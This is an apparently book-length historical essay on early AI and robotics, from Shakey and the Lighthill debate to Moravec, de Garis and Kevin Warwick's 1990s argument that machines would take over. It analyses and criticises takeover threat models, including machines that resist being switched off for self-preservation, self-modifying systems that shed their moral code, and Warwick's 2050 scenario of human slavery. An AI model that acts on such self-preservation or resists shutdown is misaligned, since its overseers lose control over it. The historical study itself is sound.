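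A planning program called STRIPS then decided what to do. Donald Michie (1973), who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh University, explained in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in Nature, why planning was difficult. He discussed a blind robot hand that can go between two places, pick things up and let them go. Even in this simple world, a program that reasons in pure logic needs to be told what each action changes and everything that it leaves unchanged. For example, it needs a statement that letting go of a block does not move the other blocks or change their colour. The list of such statements soon becomes unmanageable.

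STRIPS avoided most of them by describing each action with three short lists: what must be true beforehand, what becomes true, and what stops being true. The program assumed everything else stayed the same. Suppose a box is in room 2 and the goal is to have it in room 1. The program looks for an action that would make "the box is in room 1" true, and finds "push the box through the door". That action requires the robot to be beside the box, so the program sets this as a new goal and finds "go to the box", which requires the robot to be in room 2. The program continues until it reaches a requirement that is already met, and then the robot carries out the steps in reverse order. Michie described a harder task, in which the robot had to get a box into a particular room without ever leaving a box and a wedge in the same room. STRIPS could also save a successful plan and reuse parts of it, and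 it was designed to recover when a plan went wrong.

Shakey was a real advance on the earlier robot tortoises, but it was slow. It moved in short stages, with long pauses while its computer analysed a picture or searched for a plan.

A reader of Life (1970) would not have guessed this. In the issue of 20 November, *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) described the robot rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, a brisk walking pace, and inspecting each room until it found a block on a platform. It pushed a ramp into place, drove up and knocked the block off. The ramp task was typical of the problems that SRI set for Shakey. But Darrach also wrote that Shakey, with the right devices and some basic instructions, could travel about the moon for months without a signal from Earth. Less than three years later, Michie reported that planners of a self-guided Mars vehicle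 thought they would first need a ten-year research programme.

The article then forecast the end of human supremacy. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI, is supposed to have told Darrach that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Within months it would educate itself to genius level, and a few months after that its powers would be incalculable. Other researchers thought this timetable might be too optimistic, and many said they would need 15 years.

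Minsky later insisted that he had been misquoted. He may well have been, since the article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and presents a robot's thoughts about the size of its own wheels as chilling. Even so, others were making similar forecasts. In 1972 respected scientists wrote to the mathematician James Lighthill that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. The forecasts in Life were for 1978, or 1985 according to more cautious researchers, but no such machine existed by either date.

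Darrach also reported several arguments about danger that did not depend on Shakey. Governments and businesses would rely on computers too much to unplug them. A computer that could write its own programs might, without malice, write one that overrode its ethical instructions. A machine able to design a better machine could begin a spiral that people could not control, and Minsky reportedly said that if people were lucky, the computers "might decide to keep us as pets". These arguments are close to those of Wiener and Good, but readers met them in an article that began with a robot on wheels and promised a machine with the intelligence of a genius within eight years. The failure of that prediction gave readers good reason to distrust the timetable, but it did not justify dismissing the danger.

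### The general-purpose robot as a mirage

Lighthill, a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, had no background in AI when the chairman of Britain's Science Research Council asked him for an independent opinion of the field. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, including Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael, two leaders of the Shakey project. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, Lighthill (1972) divided the work into three categories. Category A was advanced automation for practical purposes, and category C was the use of computers to study the brain. Category B, "building robots", was supposed to join the other two into a single science. Lighthill thought that A and C had made respectable progress but that B had failed.

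He used "robot" to mean any automatic device that imitated human functions without doing useful work, including a program that played chess or moved imaginary blocks. Some of his evidence concerned sight and movement. Computers took a discouraging amount of time to tell apart everyday objects of quite different shapes, and the engineering needed to match the hand-eye co-ordination that an octopus can learn was "repellingly formidable". He also suggested, tentatively, that men built robots to make up for being unable to have children, but this is not evidence about whether the robots worked.

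Lighthill's main argument about reasoning was that the number of possible combinations grows explosively as a program has more facts to combine. If there are ten possible actions at every step, there are a million ways to take six steps and a trillion ways to take twelve. A computer that is a thousand times faster can look only three steps further. Lighthill found that programs succeeded only when people gave them a great deal of detailed knowledge about one narrow subject, as in a program that worked out the structure of chemicals. A general-purpose program seemed no closer than before.

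Michie accepted the difficulty but drew a different conclusion, which he explained with a puzzle of John McCarthy's. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62. A program that tries every arrangement has too many to check. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Since every domino covers one square of each colour, the dominoes cannot cover the board, and no search is needed to show this. For Michie, the science of AI consisted largely in discovering how a machine could store such knowledge and find it when needed. Lighthill regarded the need for human knowledge as a serious setback, because the intelligence then seemed to belong to the programmer.

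The dispute reached television in June 1973, according to *BBC TV*, a page from AIAI at Edinburgh University. Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London, under the title *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*.

Edinburgh had its own robot, Freddy, with cameras and a gripper above a moving table. Michie listed programs there that could pack simple objects, recognise a limited set of things by sight and stack rings on pegs. By 1973 Freddy could also pick the parts of a wooden toy car from a heap and assemble them. This answered the charge that hand-eye machines had achieved nothing. It was weaker evidence that a general-purpose robot was near, because Freddy's programmers had to supply the information about the parts, and a toy car on a table was the kind of small, orderly setting that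 Lighthill had complained about.

McCarthy defended AI without relying on any robot. In his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), he defined AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms, apart from their applications and from how people or animals embody them. Lighthill's three categories left this out. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, McCarthy also disputed one of Lighthill's best examples, that ordinary control engineering could already land an airliner more safely than a pilot. He replied that the airliner had radio signals and a straight, empty runway. He argued that a machine would need AI if it had to find a dirt strip by sight, tell it from a road and avoid cows, and he admitted that AI was not nearly ready to drive a car.

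McCarthy was just as severe on his own field. Much of it, he wrote, suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact with little explanation of how the program works or why it fails. The same criticism applies to public demonstrations. The Life article reported that Shakey had found the ramp, but not how much of the world SRI had simplified to make that possible. McCarthy also admitted that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that proved wrong. He himself lost a £250 bet that computers would play better chess by 1978.

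Lighthill wrote that people who studied the subject generally thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that learned from a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century, and none appeared by 2000. He declined to speculate beyond that year, and he did not discuss whether an intelligent machine would be dangerous. His report gave people a sound reason to doubt the "wild predictions" of the day, and a much better one than seeing a robot hit a wall.

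The damage to British research was considerable, but Lighthill's 1973 report did not cause all of it. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, writes that money for basic AI research dried up quickly. According to *Lighthill 1973 Report*, a page that accompanies a copy of the text, the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. But according to *Comments on Martin Lam's Article*, Lighthill's paper never went to the research council's full Council, which remained formally committed to increasing support for machine intelligence. The research council already had doubts about results and the cost of American computers. The Edinburgh department was also quarrelling over administration and access to its machines, and one of its leading members, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, took Lighthill's side.

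### What computer scientists expected

In the same Nature article, Michie published a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. It asked when a computing system would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. The answers divided roughly equally between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. Hardly anyone expected it in less than 20 years, so the forecast in Life was much earlier than most. The people who said 20 years were also too optimistic, since no computing system had reached that level by 1992.

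Respondents to the poll also rated the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

These figures are crude, because Michie did not explain how the 67 people were chosen or how many of them answered this question, and "substantial" is vague. Still, they make it hard to believe that experts in the early 1970s simply dismissed the idea. The respondents knew how badly robots worked, and most thought human-level machines were decades away, yet about half of those who answered this question did not regard takeover as a negligible risk.

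The question came from a meeting Michie organised at the Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, in June 1972. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, found an unpublished outline of the discussion in the archives. The ten participants, including McCarthy, listed dangers such as people handing decisions to machines, losing control of systems too complex to understand, and "political megalomaniacs" using machine intelligence. Michie described one case in print, a city whose telephones, electricity, traffic and banks depended on a computer network that nobody could fully understand or control any longer. This case is essentially Wiener's warning. As a precaution, Michie suggested procedures for auditing programs.

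The participants made no commitment to further work, and McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate". Powell calls this excuse disingenuous, since they had just spent several days speculating, and she thinks fear for their funding was part of the motive. That is plausible, since Lighthill's report was only a month away. But they also had an honest reason to wait, because nobody in 1972 could have tested a safeguard on a machine that did not exist. This reason was weaker for the city network, which Michie expected ordinary computing to bring about anyway.

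### Moravec's paradox

In 1973 Michie partly explained why a machine that could beat its programmer at checkers had such trouble with a doorway. Everyone can see that chess is difficult, he wrote, because most people play it badly. But after a lifetime of practice, every person is a "Grandmaster" at finding their way around a room or putting things together by hand, and so mistakes these tasks for easy ones. A computer had guided astronauts to the moon and back using equations that described everything relevant to the trip. Going to the tobacconist's would have been harder, because the stairs might be blocked, the door locked or the pavement wet.

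Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described what is now called Moravec's paradox in *Mind Children* (1988), a book that also forecast that robots would succeed humanity. He observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. In 1979 his own Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a camera, crossed a room full of chairs without help, but it took about five hours to go 20 metres because it stopped after each metre or so for ten to fifteen minutes to compute the positions of objects around it.

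Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection has built elaborate machinery into animal brains for seeing, moving and avoiding being eaten, and people use it without effort or awareness. Abstract reasoning, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it. People are therefore bad at arithmetic, and engineers can match them at it more easily than at walking, which evolution has refined for far longer.

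The observation fits the machines of the time well, but the explanation is open to objection. A skill may have evolved late because it was difficult to evolve, rather than because it is simple. Reasoning may also depend on the older machinery for seeing and moving, in which case we can infer little from its recent arrival about how hard it would be to build from nothing. Older abilities are also not always harder for engineers to reproduce. Muscles are ancient and refined, but steam engines surpassed them in strength long before anyone could build a convincing artificial hand.

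The comparison itself is also questionable, because checkers and intelligence tests have fixed rules and a small number of possible moves, and a cluttered room has neither. Lighthill had found that programs for translating languages, proving theorems and solving general problems were disappointing too, although none of them had to move. Perhaps the machines of 1988 were good at closed tasks, which their programmers could describe completely, and bad at open ones, including those that required only reasoning.

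Later work gives this objection some support. In 1972 Lighthill wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach". By the late 1990s American banks were reading cheques with neural networks, which had learned from many examples of handwritten figures instead of following rules written by people. Perception was evidently hard for machines partly because people cannot explain how they perceive, and a machine that learns from examples does not need that explanation.

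Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, accepted much of Moravec's evolutionary account but drew nearly the opposite lesson. In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990), he argued that moving and sensing must be the hard part of intelligence because they took most of evolutionary history to develop. Researchers should therefore build simple robots that cope with the real world before attempting human reasoning. His own robots worked more like Walter's tortoises than like Shakey, with direct links between sensors and motors and no central plan. On this view, a machine that cannot cross a room lacks the foundation of human intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 even though it could not move the pieces itself, but chess is a closed task, and Brooks could reasonably reply that running a factory or an army is not.

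## Kevin Warwick's argument that machines would take over, 1995 to 1999

Kevin Warwick went to the University of Reading in 1988, the year Moravec published *Mind Children*, to run its small cybernetics department. He had left school at 16 and worked in telephone engineering for about six years. *The latest in silicon implants* (Swain, 1998) reports that people there gave him many reasons why mobile phones and fibre optics would never become a reality, and that he learned from this that no one can know what is coming.

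In September 1995 Warwick took the same attitude to intelligent machines in a talk to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Connor (1995), in *Machines 'could take over planet'*, quoted him as saying that a new form of life on the planet was possible and that it would be crazy to say otherwise. He added that no mathematical or scientific theory ruled out a form of life more intelligent than people. A listener could accept this without alarm, since many things that no theory rules out never happen.

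By 1997 he was much surer. His book *March of the Machines* came out on 6 March. The next day, in the article *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) wrote that the human reign would end before long and that people were bringing the end forward "at an alarming rate".

### Five premises

The book and the article are chatty, and neither sets out the argument formally. Put as a list of premises, it runs roughly like this:

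1. People dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and not because they are stronger or faster.
2. Machines can become more intelligent than people without thinking as people do, and they are on course to do so.
3. A much more intelligent party dominates a less intelligent one, and may treat it as badly as people treat animals.
4. People will be unable to switch the machines off, because rival armed forces and whole economies will depend on them.
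5. Some machines will have a goal of self-preservation and will resist anyone who tries to stop them.

Warwick concluded that if all this was true, machines would take over. He told his readers to be ready for a life of slavery, with human farms and maybe human pets.

Warwick accepted that machines might never be conscious or think as people do, but he thought this did not matter. In a later oral-history interview with Abram (2019), *Professor Kevin Warwick*, he compared a robot with a cow or a spider, each of which is intelligent in its own way. In Salon's *Professor cyborg*, an interview from October 1999, he listed advantages that machines already had, such as speed, memory and mathematical ability. They could also sense ultraviolet light, X-rays and much else that people cannot. These advantages are real, but pocket calculators had long been far better than people at arithmetic without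 coming any closer to taking over. Warwick's argument that machines would become superior overall depended on the assumption that progress would continue until people had no advantages left.

The premise that the more intelligent party dominates generalises from one case, the human species, and Warwick supplied a counterexample. If somebody were born with 1,000 times the normal human brain power, he wrote, other people could probably put him in concrete boots, drop him in the Thames at night and sleep soundly. He meant that people had no biological rival to fear, but the example also shows that a being vastly more intelligent than its enemies can still lose if it is alone and they can capture it.

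Warwick's argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that people will be unable to switch the machines off. Wiener had worried that operators would not realise in time that they should stop a machine, whereas Warwick thought they would know but would find the consequences of stopping it too harmful.

His military example was a defence system that answers an attack with missiles or pilotless fighters without waiting for a person. If the system were intelligent, it might decide to fire first, particularly if the enemy had one too, and switching it off would leave its owners very vulnerable. Faster weapons could push a government to rely on such a system even if nobody on either side wanted machines to be in charge. In an invented example, missiles take ten minutes to arrive and officers need eight minutes to check a warning, which leaves two minutes to respond. If the enemy then builds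 missiles that arrive in six minutes, the officers cannot finish checking in time, and their government must either let a machine decide or risk losing its weapons before anyone can use them.

This is the best part of Warwick's argument, but it does not make the outcome inevitable. A country that hides some of its missiles in submarines can survive a first attack, so it can give its officers longer to think. Governments can also agree on limits. Warwick proposed an urgent "anti-proliferation treaty", according to the publisher's description of his *March of the Machines* (1997), and such a treaty would be pointless if people had already lost the power to choose.

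Warwick's civilian example was the Internet, which he thought was already too big to switch off and which people depended on too much. As they gave it more intelligence, he wrote, they would "ultimately lose control altogether". Life magazine had reported a similar argument about government and business computers in 1970, but it was more plausible in 1997, when many more people relied on networks. However, people can depend on a system without being controlled by it, as a city depends on its water supply. Dependence on a network could lead to something like a takeover only if the network had goals of its own or its owners gave it a badly chosen goal.

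Warwick filled this gap with the goal of self-preservation. Andrew (1999), reviewing the book's revised edition in *In the Mind of the Machine*, explained that the threat was to come from machines that either received this goal from their designers or evolved it. If machines vary and copy themselves, those that avoid being switched off will leave more copies, so the tendency could spread without anyone intending it. This reasoning is sound for machines that reproduce, but hardly any did in 1997. It is weaker for machines that people design and buy, since customers tend to get rid of equipment that will not switch off.

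### Networks, trading systems and missiles

Warwick used "machine" and "robot" interchangeably, and Andrew pointed out that he meant computer networks that trade directly on the stock market and self-steering weapons such as cruise missiles, as well as self-contained, human-shaped machines. The book's presentation could suggest that he feared only the human-shaped kind. Its subtitle was *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*, and its publisher's description promised to show how the Terminator, the android killer of the films, could become reality.

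According to Andrew's account of the book, the greatest threat might come from systems like the trading networks. These pursue a goal, act too fast for people to check each decision, and could easily come to include staying in operation among their goals. In his article, Warwick put more emphasis on weapons. He wrote that a network that could not physically affect the world would be "limited to" taking over banking, running the Stock Exchange and arranging trade.

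Cruise missiles are a poor example of self-preservation. A missile avoids the ground and enemy fire on its way to the target, but then blows itself up. It protects itself only as far as its makers' purpose requires, so its behaviour is no reason to expect that a weapon will put its own survival above its orders.

Critics who judged Warwick's forecast by the small robots in his laboratory were testing only part of it. The forecast also involved systems such as trading networks and cruise missiles, which do not share those robots' physical limitations. The book acknowledged an enormous gulf between his robots and machines that might challenge people. But Warwick often talked about the robots and the takeover together, which made it hard to see that the argument did not depend on the robots. In one broadcast he described how learning, communication and even "leaders" emerged among them. A reviewer,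 in The Independent's *2001 and all that*, complained that the step from there to the fear of machines taking over "remained fuzzy". The complaint was fair, since the premises about armies and networks would have supported that fear better than anything the robots did.

### When it was supposed to happen

None of the five premises contains a date, but Warwick gave dates or let other people give them for him, and those dates are inconsistent.

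Reports of what Warwick told the British Association differ by decades. Connor, who quoted him at length in September 1995, reported that a computer could match some human thinking abilities within 50 years and that the takeover could start by the end of the 21st century. Tech Monitor, drawing on the Daily Telegraph, reported that robots could be as intelligent as humans within 15 years and could decide to destroy the human race soon afterwards. Tech Monitor didn't say which year's annual conference it meant, so it may have been describing a different talk. If both reports concern 1995, Connor's is the better evidence, because he quoted Warwick directly and Tech Monitor was summarising another newspaper.

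The reporters may have given different figures because Warwick mentioned a range in his talk and they chose different parts of it. This is a guess, but the blurb of the 1997 edition of the book predicted robots more intelligent than people in "ten to 50 years", a range that includes both figures.

Warwick's book has a chapter called "In the Year 2050", parts of which Fehlinger (1999) copied from the 1998 edition into a post to a mailing list. In that chapter, machines castrate people, trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought, and keep them as labourers in camps. The labourers start work at the age of 12 and work almost 16 hours a day. Most are worn out by 27 or 28, and the machines send them to an incinerator. A few wild humans live mostly underground to escape poison gas. Sharon Marshall, who interviewed Warwick for the trade magazine Computing, reported his prediction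 that people could be at the mercy of computers by 2050.

| Source | What Warwick, or his publisher, forecast | Time given | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor, September 1995 | A computer matches some human thinking abilities | Within 50 years | 2045 |
| Connor, September 1995 | Machines could begin to take over | By the end of the next century | 2100 |
| Tech Monitor, year of talk not given | Robots could be as intelligent as humans | Within 15 years | 2010, if the talk was in 1995 |
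| Publisher's description, 1997 | Robots could be as intelligent as humans | In 10 years | 2007 |
| Blurb of the 1997 edition | Robots are more intelligent than humans | In 10 to 50 years | 2007 to 2047 |
| Warwick's article, March 1997 | Machines reach a level comparable to humans | "Not too distant future" | None |
| 1998 edition, in Fehlinger's extracts | Machines rule and keep humans as labourers | In 2050 | 2050 |
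| Marshall | Humans could be at the mercy of computers | By 2050 | 2050 |
| Salon, October 1999 | Computer brains have roughly human power or more | In 20 to 30 years | 2019 to 2029 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. A computer that matches some human abilities is a much smaller achievement than a robot as intelligent as a person, and a publisher trying to sell a book had a reason to prefer ten years to fifty. The chapter set in 2050 described a worst case, which Warwick may not have thought the most likely outcome. Even so, in 1995 he spoke of machines beginning to take over by 2100, and by 1998 he was describing a world in which, by 2050, they had ruled long enough to breed human labourers and wear them out. He did not explain why he had brought the date forward by half a century in three years. Sceptics had good reason to ignore the dates, but the premises of his argument do not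 depend on them.

### Andrew's review

A. M. Andrew's review in the cybernetics journal Kybernetes is more useful than most of the reaction to Warwick because Andrew both took the argument seriously and criticised it. He was generally sympathetic and expected most people in AI and computing to be too, but he thought the treatment of intelligence had "a flavour of tautology", since for most of the book Warwick equates intelligence with the power to dominate.

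Under Warwick's definition, "the more intelligent party dominates" means "the party with more power to dominate dominates", which is true but uninformative about machines. The definition also makes it much harder to show that machines are becoming more intelligent, because a computer that wins at chess or stores a whole library does not gain any power over people by doing so. Warwick could use the ordinary meaning of intelligence instead, but then it is doubtful that the more intelligent party always dominates.

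Andrew noticed that Warwick did not keep to his definition. When Warwick took encouragement from the lifelike behaviour of his robots, he clearly had something else in mind, because nobody thought the robots dominated the visitors. Warwick's later definition made his argument harder to defend. According to Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* (2000), a review of his book *QI*, he defined intelligence as subjective and as having many dimensions, which no single number could capture. But if a machine has a better memory and a person is better at judging other people, neither is simply more intelligent, and there may be no "more intelligent party". In *QI* Warwick still wrote that people had lived by the sword of intelligence and would die by it "in the hands of robots".

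Andrew also thought Warwick was wrong to compare a machine that could expand indefinitely with a human brain that could not. In a real conflict, Andrew argued, a breakaway faction of machines would face people working with "loyal or enslaved machines", which would make a takeover rather less likely.

Andrew's reply works well if machines rebel for independent reasons, but hardly at all if they share a flaw. Suppose there are 100 equally capable machines, each with a 10 per cent chance of turning against people. If the causes are independent, about ten will rebel, the other ninety will help to stop them, and there is practically no chance that most will rebel together. But if all 100 run the same program, and the 10 per cent is the chance that this program has a fatal flaw, then there is a 10 per cent chance that every machine rebels. For the reply to work, people would also have to know which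 machines were loyal.

He also had doubts about the pace of progress. Machines could learn in nontrivial ways, but he felt that Warwick underestimated how much more flexible and powerful biological adaptation was. Impressive results from simulated evolution did not remove these doubts, because a simulated environment leaves out so much of the real one.

None of this reassured Andrew, because he could imagine disasters in which machines never took over. Governments could use intelligent machines in human wars. Machines could have harmful side effects that people played down because the short-term benefits were so attractive, as some critics said they had with the motor car. Or people could come to depend on a machine that seemed reliable and then run into an unforeseen bug. His example was the millennium bug, which made some computer systems misread the year 2000. He thought Warwick was "jumping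 the gun" in imagining an imminent, deliberate takeover, but that machine intelligence could speed people towards disaster even while they were nominally in control.

This is much closer to Wiener's warning than to Warwick's, and it needs far fewer assumptions. It does not assume that machines will surpass people, want to survive or unite against anyone. Warwick himself argued this way in 2019, when he told Abram that a fairly simple weapon, left to learn who its friends and enemies were, might classify its makers as enemies, even if it was neither superintelligent nor part of an enormous network. If he had given that example as much prominence as the labour camps of 2050, his critics would have found his argument harder to answer.

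### Moravec's successors and de Garis's war

Like Warwick, Hans Moravec expected machines to replace people as the dominant form of life, and he welcomed the prospect.

Moravec based his timetable on estimates of computing power. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克* (2026), a Chinese account of his ideas, explains that he estimated how many operations a second the nerve cells of the retina perform and scaled the result up to the whole brain. The result was about 10 trillion operations a second. He then worked out how much computing a dollar had bought over the previous century, from clerks with pencils to mechanical calculators, valves and silicon chips. By 1988 the amount was doubling every year or two. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) reports that he projected machines would match the brain's computing power in 2028.

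If a certain sum bought 10 million operations a second in 1988 and that number doubled every two years, 20 doublings would multiply it by about a million, so the same sum would buy about 10 trillion operations a second by 2028. Even if Moravec's estimate for the brain was a thousand times too low, ten more doublings would make up the difference, delaying the date by only 20 years.

Moravec could therefore give better reasons for his date than Warwick gave for any of his. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, called Moravec's forecast of the price of computing remarkably accurate. The step from computing power to intelligence is doubtful, because a fast computer also needs the right program. Moravec allowed some extra time for this. According to the published summary of his *Robot* (1999), machines would reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050.

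In a 1995 interview with Wired, which Elon University quotes in a collection of predictions, Moravec said that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots. He expected a comfortable period before robots displaced people. If people wrote the right laws for their robots, they would live like slave owners "whose servants never complain", as the interviewer put it. Eventually the robots would leave to seek their own fortune, and their elderly human parents would quietly fade away. Moravec did not regard this as a tragedy, because he thought of the robots as humanity's children.

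Others were less calm. According to Elon University, an article in the New York Review of Books twice used the word "horrific" to describe his ideas. In a Nature review of Moravec's book and one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Casti (1999) recommended both and called them a blueprint for shoving *Homo sapiens* "off centre-stage".

Moravec and Warwick both expected machines to take over, but they disagreed about what those machines would be like. In *Robot*, Moravec wrote that intelligent machines would "share our goals and values". Calling them children makes some sense if that is true, but not otherwise. Warwick thought it unsafe to rely on intelligent robots being kind when people are so unkind to animals. By 2026 Moravec had less reason for his confidence. According to Huxiu, he admitted that he had expected engineers to write the abilities of advanced machines piece by piece, whereas modern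 neural networks develop theirs from data, and people cannot fully control the result. He still accepted that humanity would have to make way, since no species lasts for ever.

Hugo de Garis, an Australian who worked on artificial brains in Japan, expected people to start killing each other before the machines had done anything. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), which he wrote in 1989, uses the word "artilect", short for artificial intellect, for a machine that could redesign itself beyond human understanding. Such a machine would try out changes to its own structure and keep the successful ones. People could not predict the effects, because that would take more intelligence than they had. A machine that began with a sympathetic moral code might therefore lose it. He thought this could become a practical question in 20 to 50 years.

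De Garis doubted that the kind of treaty Warwick wanted would work. He thought no world state would exist in time to enforce a ban, and each military power would argue that it could not stop while the other side might be building smarter robot soldiers. He expected humanity to split into "Cosmists", who would want to build artilects as the next stage of evolution, and "Terras" (later "Terrans"), who would want to prevent it by any means. He suggested one solution was to send the Cosmists to build their machines on a distant planet, though the machines might return.

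By 2008 de Garis was predicting a war that would kill billions. In *The Artilect War*, he got this number by extending a graph of deaths in major wars: one million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three points are very little to base such a forecast on, and they leave out the period after 1945, when no war killed as many people as the Second World War. He also reported that his audiences usually split about evenly when he asked whether humanity should build artilects. The votes show disagreement, but most people who disagree about technology do not go to war over it.

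By de Garis's reasoning, such a war could begin without hostile machines, and even before the machines existed. It would need only enough people who believed Warwick's forecast and enough others who welcomed it, as Moravec did. De Garis sided with both groups. In a draft of his book on the subject, also titled *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), he described his religious awe at the prospect of building godlike creatures and his terror of what might follow, and said that he intended to carry on.

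### Joining human brains to machines

Warwick proposed that people respond to the danger by becoming partly machine. He hinted at this in 1995, when he said that people would be left behind unless they found ways of "clipping extra power on to our brains". In 1999 he told Salon that machine intelligence had to connect in some way to the human brain, and that it was "a race against time". In a later BBVA OpenMind interview, *In the future we will link our brains with artificial intelligence systems*, he still said that enhancing people with AI was "the way we have to go".

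Because Warwick held that the more intelligent party dominates, his remedy was for people to stay in charge by becoming more intelligent. His first experiment had little to do with increasing intelligence. In August 1998 his doctor put a glass capsule about 23 millimetres long into his left arm, where it stayed for nine days. A chip inside it identified him to sensors around his department, so that doors opened, lights came on and a recorded voice greeted him. Rudall (1999), in *Cyber-humans*, noted that the system could also show his position on any screen in the department's network. The Christian Science Monitor's *Microchip Under His Skin* pointed out that a smart card in his jacket pocket would have had the same effects.

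Warwick told the Monitor that one school of thought saw implants as the way for people to keep up with machines. But he later told Abram that the idea for his own implant came from work on an "intelligent building" that already tracked people by their cards. The chip sent his location to a computer and did not enhance his brain. His next experiment was more ambitious. In 2002, according to Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*, a connection to the nerves in his forearm let him close a robotic hand in Reading by closing his own hand in New York. Sending a movement 3,400 miles was impressive, but the connection did not make him more intelligent.

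Even if implants improved, they might not solve the problem Warwick described. Suppose, crudely, that a human brain contributes 1 unit of intelligence and the machine attached to it contributes M. The combination has 1 + M, which is always more than the machine has alone. But while the person doubles the total when M is 1, they add only a tenth of one per cent when M is 1,000, and a rival machine that saved time by leaving the person out might well win. The combination keeps its advantage only if people contribute something that machines cannot supply themselves, and Warwick had argued that in the long run there would be very little of that.

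A cyborg might not side with ordinary people. Warwick told Salon that after a few days with the implant he had begun to feel close to the computer, and that linking a brain to a machine would change a person's "values and judgment". By his own argument about animals, ordinary people could not then rely on these superior beings to treat them well. De Garis forecast that the Terrans would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect, and would attack both without waiting to see how they behaved.

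Andrew's review suggests that people could instead work alongside loyal machines, without surgery. Warwick's best answer would be that a keyboard is too slow. In his chapter on 2050, people can follow the machines' orders, but far more slowly than the machines communicate with each other. If speed decides who is in charge, a direct connection to the brain might help, but only if the brain could keep up, which a chip in the arm could not test.

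## How the Reading robots worked and what they showed

In the 1990s Warwick usually illustrated his warnings with a group of small wheeled robots that their builders had named the Seven Dwarfs. His colleague David Keating had started the research in about 1990, and Ian Kelly, a doctoral student, built the versions that could communicate with one another.

The robots did look like toys. Reuters described them in November 1996 as tricycle-like, six inches (15 cm) high and about 600 grams. But unlike Shakey, which depended on a computer in another room, they carried everything they needed. In *Behaviour and learning in completely autonomous mobile robots*, Warwick, Kelly and colleagues (1995) emphasised that no cable connected the robots to a power supply or a computer and that nobody controlled them by radio. The paper put the word "intelligent" in quotation marks.

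Warwick was less restrained in front of an audience. According to Tech Monitor, he told the British Association that in one mode the robots charged around at random but all ran away from anyone who moved towards them, and that they could also travel in file like ducks. He said that each had its own character, that nobody could predict what it would do next, and that some were "pretty obnoxious". A few simple rules can produce most of the behaviour he described.

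### Learning to avoid a wall

*Shared experience learning on a pair of autonomous mobile robots* (Kelly and Keating, 1996) describes robots with three sets of ultrasonic sonar, which detects objects by the echoes of sounds too high for people to hear. One set faced forwards, one to the front-left and one to the front-right. The program used the echoes to classify the robot's surroundings as one of five situations: nothing near, something distant on the left, something distant on the right, something near on the left, or something near on the right. Each of the robot's two motors could run forwards, run backwards or stop, so there were 3 × 3 = 9 possible actions.

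For each of the five circumstances, the program kept a separate table, which Kelly and Keating called a fuzzy automaton, that gave every action a probability. The program chose an action at random, weighted by these probabilities. The robot carried out the action for a short time, and the program then checked the result against two rules: going forwards was good if nothing was in range, and getting further away from something was good if it was fairly near. A success raised the probability of choosing that action in that circumstance, and a failure lowered it.

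The size of the change depends on a number called the learning rate. Suppose it is one fifth and the program uses a simple update rule common in such systems. After a success, the program takes a fifth of each other action's probability and adds it to the successful one. After a failure, it takes a fifth of the failed action's probability and divides it equally among the other eight.

When an untrained robot is close to a wall on its left, all nine actions have the same probability, 11.1 per cent. If the program chooses both motors forwards, the robot gets closer to the wall, and the action counts as a failure. If on the next spin it chooses left motor forwards and right motor backwards, the robot turns right, away from the wall, and the action counts as a success.

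| Action when something is near on the left | At the start | After going forwards fails | After turning right succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both motors forwards | 11.1% | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| Left forwards, right backwards | 11.1% | 11.4% | 29.1% |
| Each of the other seven actions | 11.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% |

If the robot turned right successfully four more times in a row, the probability of turning right would reach about 71 per cent. After ten successes it would be about 90 per cent. The robot would still occasionally do something else, because the choice remains random.

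The example also suggests that rewards were more useful than punishments because a success identifies an action that works, while a failure counts against one action and leaves eight others to try. Kelly reported in his doctoral thesis, *The Development of Shared Experience Learning in a Group of Mobile Robots*, that rewards alone gave much better results than punishments alone, and that a combination of the two was best.

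This was real learning, since nobody had told the robot to turn right when there was a wall on its left. The two rules defined a good result without specifying how to achieve it. But the robot could learn very little. Once training had settled down, it had in effect one preferred action for each of the five circumstances. With nine actions available, there are only 9⁵, or 59,049, possible combinations, and the robot could not learn anything outside them however long it ran.

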